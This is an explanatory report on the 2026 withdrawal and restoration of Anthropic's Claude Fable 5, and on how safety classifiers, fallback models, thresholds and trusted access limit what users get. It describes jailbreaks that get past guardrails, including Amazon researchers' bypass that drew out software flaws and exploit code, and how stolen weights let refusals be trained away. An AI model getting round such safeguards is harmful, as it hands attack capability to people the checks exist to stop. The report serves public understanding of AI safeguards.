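# Restoring restricted AI models by tightening their guardrails, and what it costs in performance

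## What does it mean to weaken a model so that it can be released?

Some AI models are good enough at dangerous work, such as breaking into computer systems, that their developers hesitate to release them to the public at full strength. A common compromise is to release a weakened version that helps with most tasks but refuses the rest or does them badly. For example, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company withdrew Claude Fable 5 worldwide after the US government put it under export controls in June 2026, then restored it on 1 July with a stricter filter on requests about computer security.

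A model described as "weakened" may have lost a skill, may still have the skill but sit behind a filter, or may be fully intact but open only to a short list of customers. These cases leave quite different risks, and a user may not be able to tell them apart.

### The model and the product around it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time: a single program that writes text, computer code and much else on request. Fable 5 was one when Anthropic launched it on 9 June 2026. (The line has moved on since: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* is the product page of a later version.)

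Engineers train such a model on enormous amounts of text and other data instead of writing out the rules it follows. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, which are the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so most developers of the strongest models keep the weights to themselves.

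Users of these models therefore never have a copy of the weights. A person types into an app, or a programmer connects other software to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for instance, may pass every question to a model that a different company runs. Either way, the developer's software receives the request first, passes it to the model and returns the answer. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system for this reason. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Such a system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers.

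A developer can therefore change what users get without changing the model's weights. Anthropic did this in August 2026. Until then, a filter had diverted almost all biology questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model. Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules and retrained the filter, which is separate from Fable 5 and much smaller. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that diversions fell by about 85% in the company's own tests.

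Developers who publish their models' weights give up this kind of control. Nobody can recall the copies, and as Bengio and colleagues explain, people who have them can delete the filtering code or train the refusals away. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do the same. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

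### Guardrails and how they go wrong

A *guardrail* is any measure that stops a model from giving certain kinds of help, such as writing a threatening letter to a neighbour. Companies and official documents often call it a "safeguard". The guardrail may be part of the model itself, which the developer has trained to decline, or part of the surrounding software that handles requests.

The filter in the Fable 5 case is a *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as risky. An email spam filter works similarly, sorting each message as spam or not spam. According to an Anthropic help page, the company's classifiers check every request that users send to Fable 5.

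The system can pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. This is called a *fallback*. Someone who asked Fable 5 in its first weeks what a blood test result meant might have received an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, along with a notice of the switch. Anthropic argued at the launch that this is a far better experience than an outright refusal. That is fair, though the user still gets the weaker model's answer.

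The blood test question was a *false positive*, a harmless request that a guardrail blocks. Another example would be a pupil's request for help with a biology lesson, if the better model is not available for it. Some false positives are mistakes. Others result from a deliberate choice, because a developer can set a classifier to block a band of requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This band is the *safety margin*. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch and said that it expected users to find the result frustrating.

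Guardrails also fail by letting through requests they should block. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets past a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who wants to start a car without its key and asks how to reach the ignition switch in one conversation and about the wiring in another. Each question looks like ordinary car repair. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

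Classifiers are hard to build partly because many dangerous requests don't look dangerous. The knowledge involved is *dual-use*, meaning that it is useful for protection or research and also for attack. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. A programmer might type this request to repair her own website, and a thief who has copied her code might type the same words. OpenAI has observed elsewhere that defensive and offensive security work often rest on the same underlying knowledge. The same problem arises in biology. Anthropic points out that scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In such cases, a filter that reads only the request has little evidence of the user's purpose,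 so it can block people with honest purposes. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some of OpenAI's security partners complained that earlier GPT models had sometimes refused their dual-use questions.

How much this matters depends on *uplift*, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A pancake recipe from a model gives a cook almost no uplift, since any cookbook has one. Helping a tenant with no legal training write a sound appeal against an eviction may give a lot. Researchers measure uplift by comparing people who have the model with people who have, say, only the internet. Uplift is central to any argument about guardrails because blocking an answer that a search engine also gives protects nobody.

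### Capability, delivery and access

A developer can try to weaken a model by removing a skill from its weights. It can leave certain material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or it can use "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress what the model has already learned. Anthropic tried something like this while training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released before Fable 5. The trade site ITPro quoted the company as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cybersecurity skills. Where these methods work, they lower the model's *underlying capability*, meaning what it can do without guardrails.

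Fable 5 is a different case because the skill stays in the weights and the product withholds it. This lowers *delivered capability*, which is what a user gets from the product, counting refusals and fallbacks. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) tells developers that the model ships with safeguards that limit its performance in risky areas. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model to a small group of security organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Its developer documentation, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes the two as equal in capability, with classifiers only on Fable 5. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in its early data involved no fallback, and that in those sessions the two products perform effectively the same.

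Training a model to refuse is harder to classify because it changes the weights, but it still counts as withholding. A model that has learned to decline a request may still be able to fulfil it, and developers can train a model to be more or less forthcoming with the same skill. OpenAI explained in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.5 for security specialists, mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be significantly more capable. The useful test is therefore what the model can do without its guardrails, wherever the developer put them.

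The remaining option is to leave the model as strong as it is and limit *access*, the set of people who may use it. Companies often do this through *trusted access*, in which verified users get a version with fewer guardrails. OpenAI's programme has several tiers, and Axios reported that higher levels of verification unlock more powerful capabilities. In a side-by-side comparison published by OpenAI, an ordinary user who asks for a demonstration of a published flaw gets a refusal or a safer alternative, while a vetted defender gets the demonstration. The reasoning behind such schemes is that, as OpenAI put it, "risk isn't defined by the model alone", but also depends on who is using it.

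Developers mix these methods. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, which the public gets with a filter and an approved list of users gets without one. This makes it easy to confuse what the model can do with what the public can use it for. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) opens by explaining that the model "will be blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks", but a blocked model can still have the capabilities that the headline describes as missing. Anthropic also wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the model provides no unique offensive capabilities, citing the strength of its safeguards. That is reasonable as a description of what users can get from Fable 5, but it would be false of the underlying model, which the same post ranks above all but the most skilled human security experts.

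### One request under each method

To see why the difference matters, suppose Maria runs a small online bakery and wrote its login page herself. She pastes the code into a chat and asks the model to find any flaw that would let a stranger into her customers' accounts, and to write a short program proving that the flaw is real. The code has a subtle flaw of this kind, which a frontier model at full strength would find.

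Suppose the developer has removed the skill from the weights. The model reads the code, misses the flaw and gives sensible general advice, such as limiting password attempts and keeping the software up to date.

Now suppose the model still has the skill, but a classifier screens for requests like Maria's. It flags her message because she asked for a working attack, and an older model answers instead. The older model also misses the flaw and gives her the same advice about passwords and updates.

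Or suppose the developer puts no filter on the strong model but offers it only to vetted security firms. Maria's bakery doesn't qualify, so her app runs the older model and she gets the same advice again.

Each time she ends up with the same paragraph of text and the same hole in her login page. (If the product announces its fallbacks, as Fable 5 does, she will at least know in the filtered case that a better answer exists.)

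The three kinds of limit work differently against a criminal who has a stolen copy of Maria's code. If the skill has been removed thoroughly, clever wording gets him nothing, and even a copy of the weights would be of little use to him, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have so far found robust removal hard to achieve. If the skill sits behind a classifier, one good jailbreak gets him the flaw and the program that exploits it. If the limit is on access, no wording will help, because the model he can reach is the weak one. He has to get hold of an approved firm's account or find an accomplice inside the firm. OpenAI is evidently concerned about stolen accounts. According to its announcement, it has required individual members with access to its most permissive security models to use stronger account protection since 1 June 2026. Neither a classifier nor a limit on access protects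 against someone who steals the weights.

The methods also differ in how easily a developer can reverse them. Anthropic needed several weeks to rewrite and retrain its biology classifier. Adding Maria to a list of approved users takes as long as checking who she is. A developer can restore a skill removed from the weights only by training the model further or returning to an earlier copy. Until then, security firms can't use that skill to protect people like Maria either.

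When an authority demands tighter guardrails before a model can return, it is therefore not obvious that they are worthwhile. That depends on what users lose, which users lose it, and how much safer anyone is as a result. Part of the loss is the performance that a model gives up on ordinary tasks because of its safety training or guardrails, which researchers call the safety tax. Anthropic acknowledged some of this loss when Fable 5 came back, saying that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding. This affects people in Maria's position and hardly affects the approved users of Mythos 5. The gain in safety depends on uplift. If the criminal can find the same flaw with another company's freely available model, he will use that model instead, and the filter will mostly keep Maria from getting her answer.

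## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, and how did it come back?

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 a little over three days after it became available, and it stayed off for nearly three weeks. Both sides agree that researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's guardrails, that Amazon told the US government, and that the Commerce Department put the model under export controls on 12 June. They disagree about how serious the bypass was and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to deal with it. Most public information about the private calls comes from anonymous officials and company insiders, so the account below identifies who is speaking.

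### Distrust before the launch

Anthropic first shared a Mythos model in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, a programme in which a small group of organisations would use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a reconstruction for Fortune, reports that the programme began with 12 US technology and financial firms, then added about 40 more US software companies in consultation with security agencies.

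Two unnamed White House officials told The Washington Post, in a story The Spokesman-Review ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that roughly 50 more already had access. They said Anthropic took days to identify the additional organisations, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off the telecommunications company and had never withheld its name. The officials said some in the administration were already weighing export controls by then, weeks before Fable 5 was released.

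Anthropic also had an older dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic challenged the label in court. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly denied that this dispute was connected to the June order. The disagreement over the Mythos list is harder to dismiss as a factor, because the officials themselves brought it up.

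### Amazon's report and the calls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection.

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 soon got past its safeguards. They got the model to point out a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion in the company, promptly told Anthropic.

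Accounts differ on how the finding reached the White House. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass almost by chance on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber skills of every company's frontier models. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* cites a Politico source who said Amazon was instead responding to the administration's request for feedback. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

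Axios's sources said at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. It is unclear what those companies had found, and Anthropic's later account covers only the Amazon report.

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ most on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. Another told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". People on Anthropic's side described no such appeals. Axios' source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified national security threat.

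The order did not arrive until 5:21 p.m., nearly three hours after that deadline would have passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls that day with officials including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and argued that they had misunderstood what Amazon had found. So there were hours of talks, as the officials say, and there may well have been an ultimatum in the middle of them. (The two sides even disagree about where Amodei was. Officials claimed that the company first told them he was at a wellness retreat, which a spokesperson called "absolutely false".)

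Accounts differ on whether Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 online by repairing it. Sacks gave the administration's account in a post on X, quoted in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied this, saying that Anthropic never refused to fix anything and that the first call contained only the demand to take Fable 5 down. If the 90-minute deadline was real, Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in time, so it had little real choice between fixing the model and withdrawing it. But it could have paused access while it worked on a classifier, and an unnamed source familiar with the government's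 thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough.

### The order

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in News Times. The letter did not ban the models outright, but Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties for breaking the rule.

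The phrase "wherever located" extended the restriction to foreign nationals inside the United States. US export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, which lawyers call a *deemed export*. The restriction would therefore have covered a French student using Fable 5 in Boston, as well as Anthropic's own foreign engineers. American citizens could have kept using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, while leaving its other models available.

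The order's legal basis was unusual. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, four members of Congress wrote that they understood the order to be an "is informed" notice, in which the Commerce Department tells one company directly that it needs a licence for a particular item, without first writing a general rule. The regulation they cited concerns the risk that foreign military intelligence will use the item. They asked for the factual basis of that finding and the technical evaluations behind it, and asked whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide.

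Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood "on very shaky legal ground". He argued that the powers Lutnick used were not designed for AI systems open to the public, particularly when users only send requests to a model and never receive a copy of it. The order might also raise a free-speech problem, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

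### What the two sides were arguing about

Officials often criticized Anthropic's attitude. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business, and Axios' source spoke of a "lack of seriousness". The underlying disagreement was about what a bypass proves.

The officials were worried about Fable 5's underlying capability. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, so if its guardrails have one flaw, somebody may find a larger one and reach the skills that Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, the Amazon report convinced officials that such jailbreaks were close. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that a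 weaker model could have given Amazon's researchers the same answers, since that model lacks the more dangerous skills that a further jailbreak could expose.

Anthropic reviewed what the bypass had found and published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same evening. The company said the bypass had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without one. It called the jailbreak narrow and said none of its testers had found a universal one. The testers, who included Anthropic, private firms, the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours in total probing the safeguards.

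On the narrow point, Anthropic has the better evidence. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had found flaws by asking the kind of question defenders ask every day, which is what the model is for. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a randomly chosen reader, but she spoke on the record. The opposing claims are much vaguer. Fox Business reported that the workaround opened Mythos' full cyber abilities, but didn't describe anything the model had done to show it. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw enough evidence of a serious vulnerability, but gave no details either.

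The broader worry, that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, is harder to dismiss, and Anthropic conceded in its statement that this will probably happen. But that was just as true on 9 June, when Anthropic released the model with warnings about it and the government apparently let the release go ahead. A minor bypass three days later added little to what people already knew about guardrails.

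Anthropic's most quoted argument was that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Whether that is right depends on the standard. If any bypass of any model is grounds for recall, the argument is correct, because every guardrail in use can be bypassed in some way. If the standard covers only models as strong as Mythos, it did not apply to most products on sale in June 2026, but it would apply to each company's new models once they reached that level. Something similar happened to OpenAI within two weeks, when it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

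The company wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It complained that it had received a letter with no specifics and had heard about the supposed jailbreak only by word of mouth.

On Sunday 14 June, a group of cybersecurity experts, technology executives and investors published a letter asking the administration to reverse the order, arguing that security research should lead to better products, not bans. The first signatory, former Facebook chief security officer Alex Stamos, told The Washington Post, "There was a speeding ticket, and they gave Fable the death penalty." Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reported that more than 100 experts were demanding a reversal.

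A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic said that nobody had raised this in its conversations about the order. The claim rests on one unnamed source, but it fits the row over the South Korean firm and would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's guardrails, but Mythos 5 has fewer guardrails to bypass, so its main risk is that the wrong people get an account.

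### From the order to an agreement

Officials asked Anthropic on Friday morning to send its technical experts to Washington, and one official complained to The Washington Post that they did not arrive until Sunday night. Anthropic replied that its senior staff had met officials by video throughout the weekend. Its staff were due at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

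Only unnamed sources have described what the government wanted at this stage. One official told The Washington Post that the administration would lift the controls once Anthropic had accounted for everyone who had received Mythos and had made Fable 5 harder to jailbreak. Some press accounts said officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts think this is impossible with present methods, and the eventual settlement did not require it.

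Relations began to improve on Wednesday 17 June, when Trump and Amodei sat in the same round-table discussion at the G7 summit in France. On Thursday Politico reported that the two sides were working on a joint way of judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. On Friday Axios asked Trump whether Anthropic was a threat to national security, and he answered "not now, but a week ago, maybe", according to Business Pundit's commentary on the interview, *Last week Anthropic was a national security threat*. Both models were still offline, and nobody had announced a technical fix.

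Anthropic also changed its negotiator. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei kept his distance. People familiar with the talks told the reporters this reduced friction.

### Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners to access" Mythos 5. Semafor broke the news in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), reporting that more than 100 institutions had been approved, including large companies and government agencies. Wingrove and Metz counted about 200 firms with access to Mythos before the order.

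According to the passages of the letter in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an attached "Annex A", or to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time and to revise the licence rules "should circumstances change". The June order still applied to everyone else, and Fable 5 remained restricted.

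The model with fewer guardrails came back first, even though the affair had started with a hole in Fable 5's guardrails. The government could check the list of 100 organisations that would use it one by one. Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account, so its return depended on how well its guardrails worked.

Four days later, on Tuesday 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Frenkel and Swanson, who saw his letter, quote him in The New York Times as writing that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks. On X he wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no US law required a company to get approval before releasing an AI model.

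Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services on Wednesday 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as soon as it could. Fable 5 now had a stricter filter, and Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to its other partners, including the foreign ones, but it was still coordinating with the government on when they could have it back. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a return to the earlier status quo, which is not quite right given these remaining restrictions.

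### What Anthropic changed

On Tuesday evening, the public still did not know what had satisfied the government. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, reported for CNN that neither side had described any change to Fable 5. Anthropic then explained in its redeployment post that it had worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. (CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, but Anthropic did not claim a figure that precise.) The company mentioned no retraining of Fable 5 itself, so its account suggests that the model that came back on 1 July had the same skills as the one it had switched off.

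Anthropic still considered the bypass minor because Amazon's technique worked only within the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests, where it unlocked routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, much weaker models could do the same work. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre had also examined both the old and the new safeguards and thought highly of them.

If this is accurate, the government took a leading product off the market over behaviour its maker considered harmless, then allowed the product back after the maker agreed to block that behaviour. Officials could answer that the new classifier closes a gap that someone might have widened later. Neither side has published evidence of how likely that was.

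### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick attached conditions to the release. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, summarises the letter of 30 June, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks on its own initiative, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to keep these commitments or if circumstances change. *Ceasefire, not peace treaty*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists the same commitments.

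Anthropic's own list is longer and more specific. For any model that "materially advances" what AI can do in areas that matter to national security, Anthropic will give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. When it learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify the government and share the safeguards it builds in response so officials can test them. It will also give the government computing power for testing and research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

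Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. The promise to quickly report jailbreaks and patterns of misuse most directly addresses the problem in June, when officials heard about the bypass from Amazon.

The company also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria:

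- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people can find out about it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score very low on the first two. It might score higher on the others, because if Moussouris is right that the researchers asked ordinary questions, anyone could have asked them. Anthropic gave no rule for combining the four scores, so it is unclear how the draft would have rated the June incident overall. Giving most weight to the comparison with existing tools would favour the company's view, while starting from the strength of the model behind the guardrail would be closer to the officials' view.

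### Terms that remain unpublished

Lutnick's letters reached the public through reporters who had seen them. Even the four members of Congress had to rely on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts to describe the June order. The quoted passages leave out most of what another developer would want to know.

The coverage doesn't include the names in Annex A or the grounds for including or dropping an organisation. Lutnick mentioned "protocols and standards" for releases without explaining them, as Axios pointed out. He also didn't specify which malicious activity Anthropic must report, or how soon. The coverage contains no test for the "circumstances" that would bring the controls back, and no figure for how reliably a classifier must block a known bypass. The 99% figure is Anthropic's description of what it built, and may or may not match what the government asked for.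 The coverage also omits the technical evidence behind the original order, including whatever the National Security Agency concluded.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a bypass would help people repeat it, but that doesn't explain why the criteria for release should be secret. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". A company about to release a model as strong as Mythos could learn from the Fable 5 case that officials may step in after a single report from a competitor, but not how good its guardrails would have to be to prevent that.

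## How do classifiers and fallback models reduce what users get?

July's stricter classifier changed the product but apparently not the model, so what users get depends on how the system scores each request and what threshold the company sets for blocking.

### From request to answer

Suppose a programmer's photo-sharing site crashes whenever someone uploads a damaged image file. He pastes the image-handling code into Fable 5 and asks why. This is an everyday debugging question, but an attacker might start with it too, since a file that crashes a program can sometimes be altered to take over the program.

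Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Fable 5, describes a two-stage check for requests like this one. First, a *probe* screens all traffic while Fable 5 processes it. A probe is a very small classifier that works from the model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as they process the text, rather than from the text itself. It multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results. A high total means the activations look like those that harmful exchanges produce. If the score is suspicious, the system sends the exchange to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the exchange is blocked.

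Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give the arithmetic for a similar system. Anthropic built it to guard an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For an exchange that reaches the second stage,

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the probe gives the programmer's question a score of 1.2, because crashes and malformed files often come up in attacks, and the larger classifier gives it −0.4, because the code is plainly his own. (Both numbers are invented.) The final score is 0.66 − 0.18 = 0.48. The system blocks the question if this score is above a set *threshold*. Fable 5 answers him if the threshold is 1 but not if it is 0.3, even though the question and the model are the same.

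The screening continues while the model writes. Language models produce text in *tokens*, pieces about as long as a short word, and the system can keep scoring as they arrive and stop an answer partway. This matters most for long tasks. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build working attacks on the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. The flags may have come so late because the early steps, such as reading code and reproducing a crash, look much like ordinary debugging.

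What happens after a block depends on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic (2026) states in the revised card that the web, desktop and phone apps automatically send the request to the newest Claude Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) and show the user a notice. The API has no fallback by default and returns the reason for the block as a category that a program can read. Developers can write code that retries with another model or ask Anthropic's servers to do this automatically. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back, and developers can't change that.

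The same false positive can therefore do little harm to one user and a lot to another. The programmer in the app gets Opus 4.8's explanation of his crash, which may be perfectly good. If he had built an automatic crash-fixing tool on the API and never planned for refusals, the tool would get a reason code instead of an answer and might stop. A fallback can also last beyond the request that caused it. On one coding benchmark, Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task once Fable 5's safeguards had fired.

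### How Anthropic trains a classifier

A classifier needs examples of what to block and what to allow, preferably many thousands of each. Real examples of people seeking help with chemical weapons are rare, and a company would have to collect new ones whenever it changed its rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic avoids this by having language models write the examples.

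The process starts with a *constitution*, a set of rules in ordinary English. (Anthropic uses the same word for the document that sets out how Claude should behave.) The classifier's constitution lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up production of restricted chemicals. The harmless list includes common medications, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless list essential for limiting needless refusals. If chemistry appeared only in the harmful examples, the classifier could learn to block chemistry in general.

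Next, a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has trained to be useful but not to refuse, writes questions for every category on both lists. It also writes harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removes any refusals. Software then creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. A model also generates new jailbreaks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless material from outside contractors, not from users' chats. Finally, engineers further train a fairly small language model on all these labelled examples.

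This method is attractive mainly because a developer can change what the classifier blocks by editing the rules, generating new examples and retraining. Anthropic did this for biology in August. It adapted the recipe for Fable 5's cyber classifiers, starting from exchanges that broke its rules and adding attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

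The 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer. Classifying the answer was harder because it had to happen before the model finished writing. Sharma and colleagues trained the answer classifier to predict, at every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If the score at any token crossed the threshold, the system stopped the answer there.

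An early prototype of Anthropic's classifiers, designed to be as hard as possible to get past, refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat site. The team then expanded the list of what counts as harmless, reset the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers on a constitution for chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks that the team had kept out of the training data, the model blocked over 95% of attempts with the new classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed by 23.7%.

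The 0.38-point increase comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, too few for a precise estimate. It also averages over users, most of whom never mention chemistry, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The refusal rate also depends on the rules. With a constitution covering the wider set of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

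### Choosing a threshold

Every classifier of this kind lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones. Lowering the threshold reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. For instance, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on longer chats from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and by at most five points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound risky.

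Even a false-positive rate of 1% or 5% can block more harmless requests than harmful ones, because harmless requests are far more common. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, though the true proportion could be very different. The first row below shows results for a classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The second row shows a stricter setting, which catches 99.9% and wrongly blocks 5%.

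| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99.9 | 0.1 | 49,995 |

About one in a hundred blocked requests is harmful at the looser setting, compared with about one in five hundred at the stricter setting. Moving to the stricter setting blocks roughly 40,000 more harmless requests and about one more harmful request.

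In this example, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if letting one more harmful request through would do more damage than about 44,000 mistaken blocks. If each mistaken block wastes five minutes, that is about 3,700 hours of people's time. Preventing a real step towards a biological weapon would be well worth those hours, but withholding a piece of code that anyone can find with a search engine would be nowhere near worth them.

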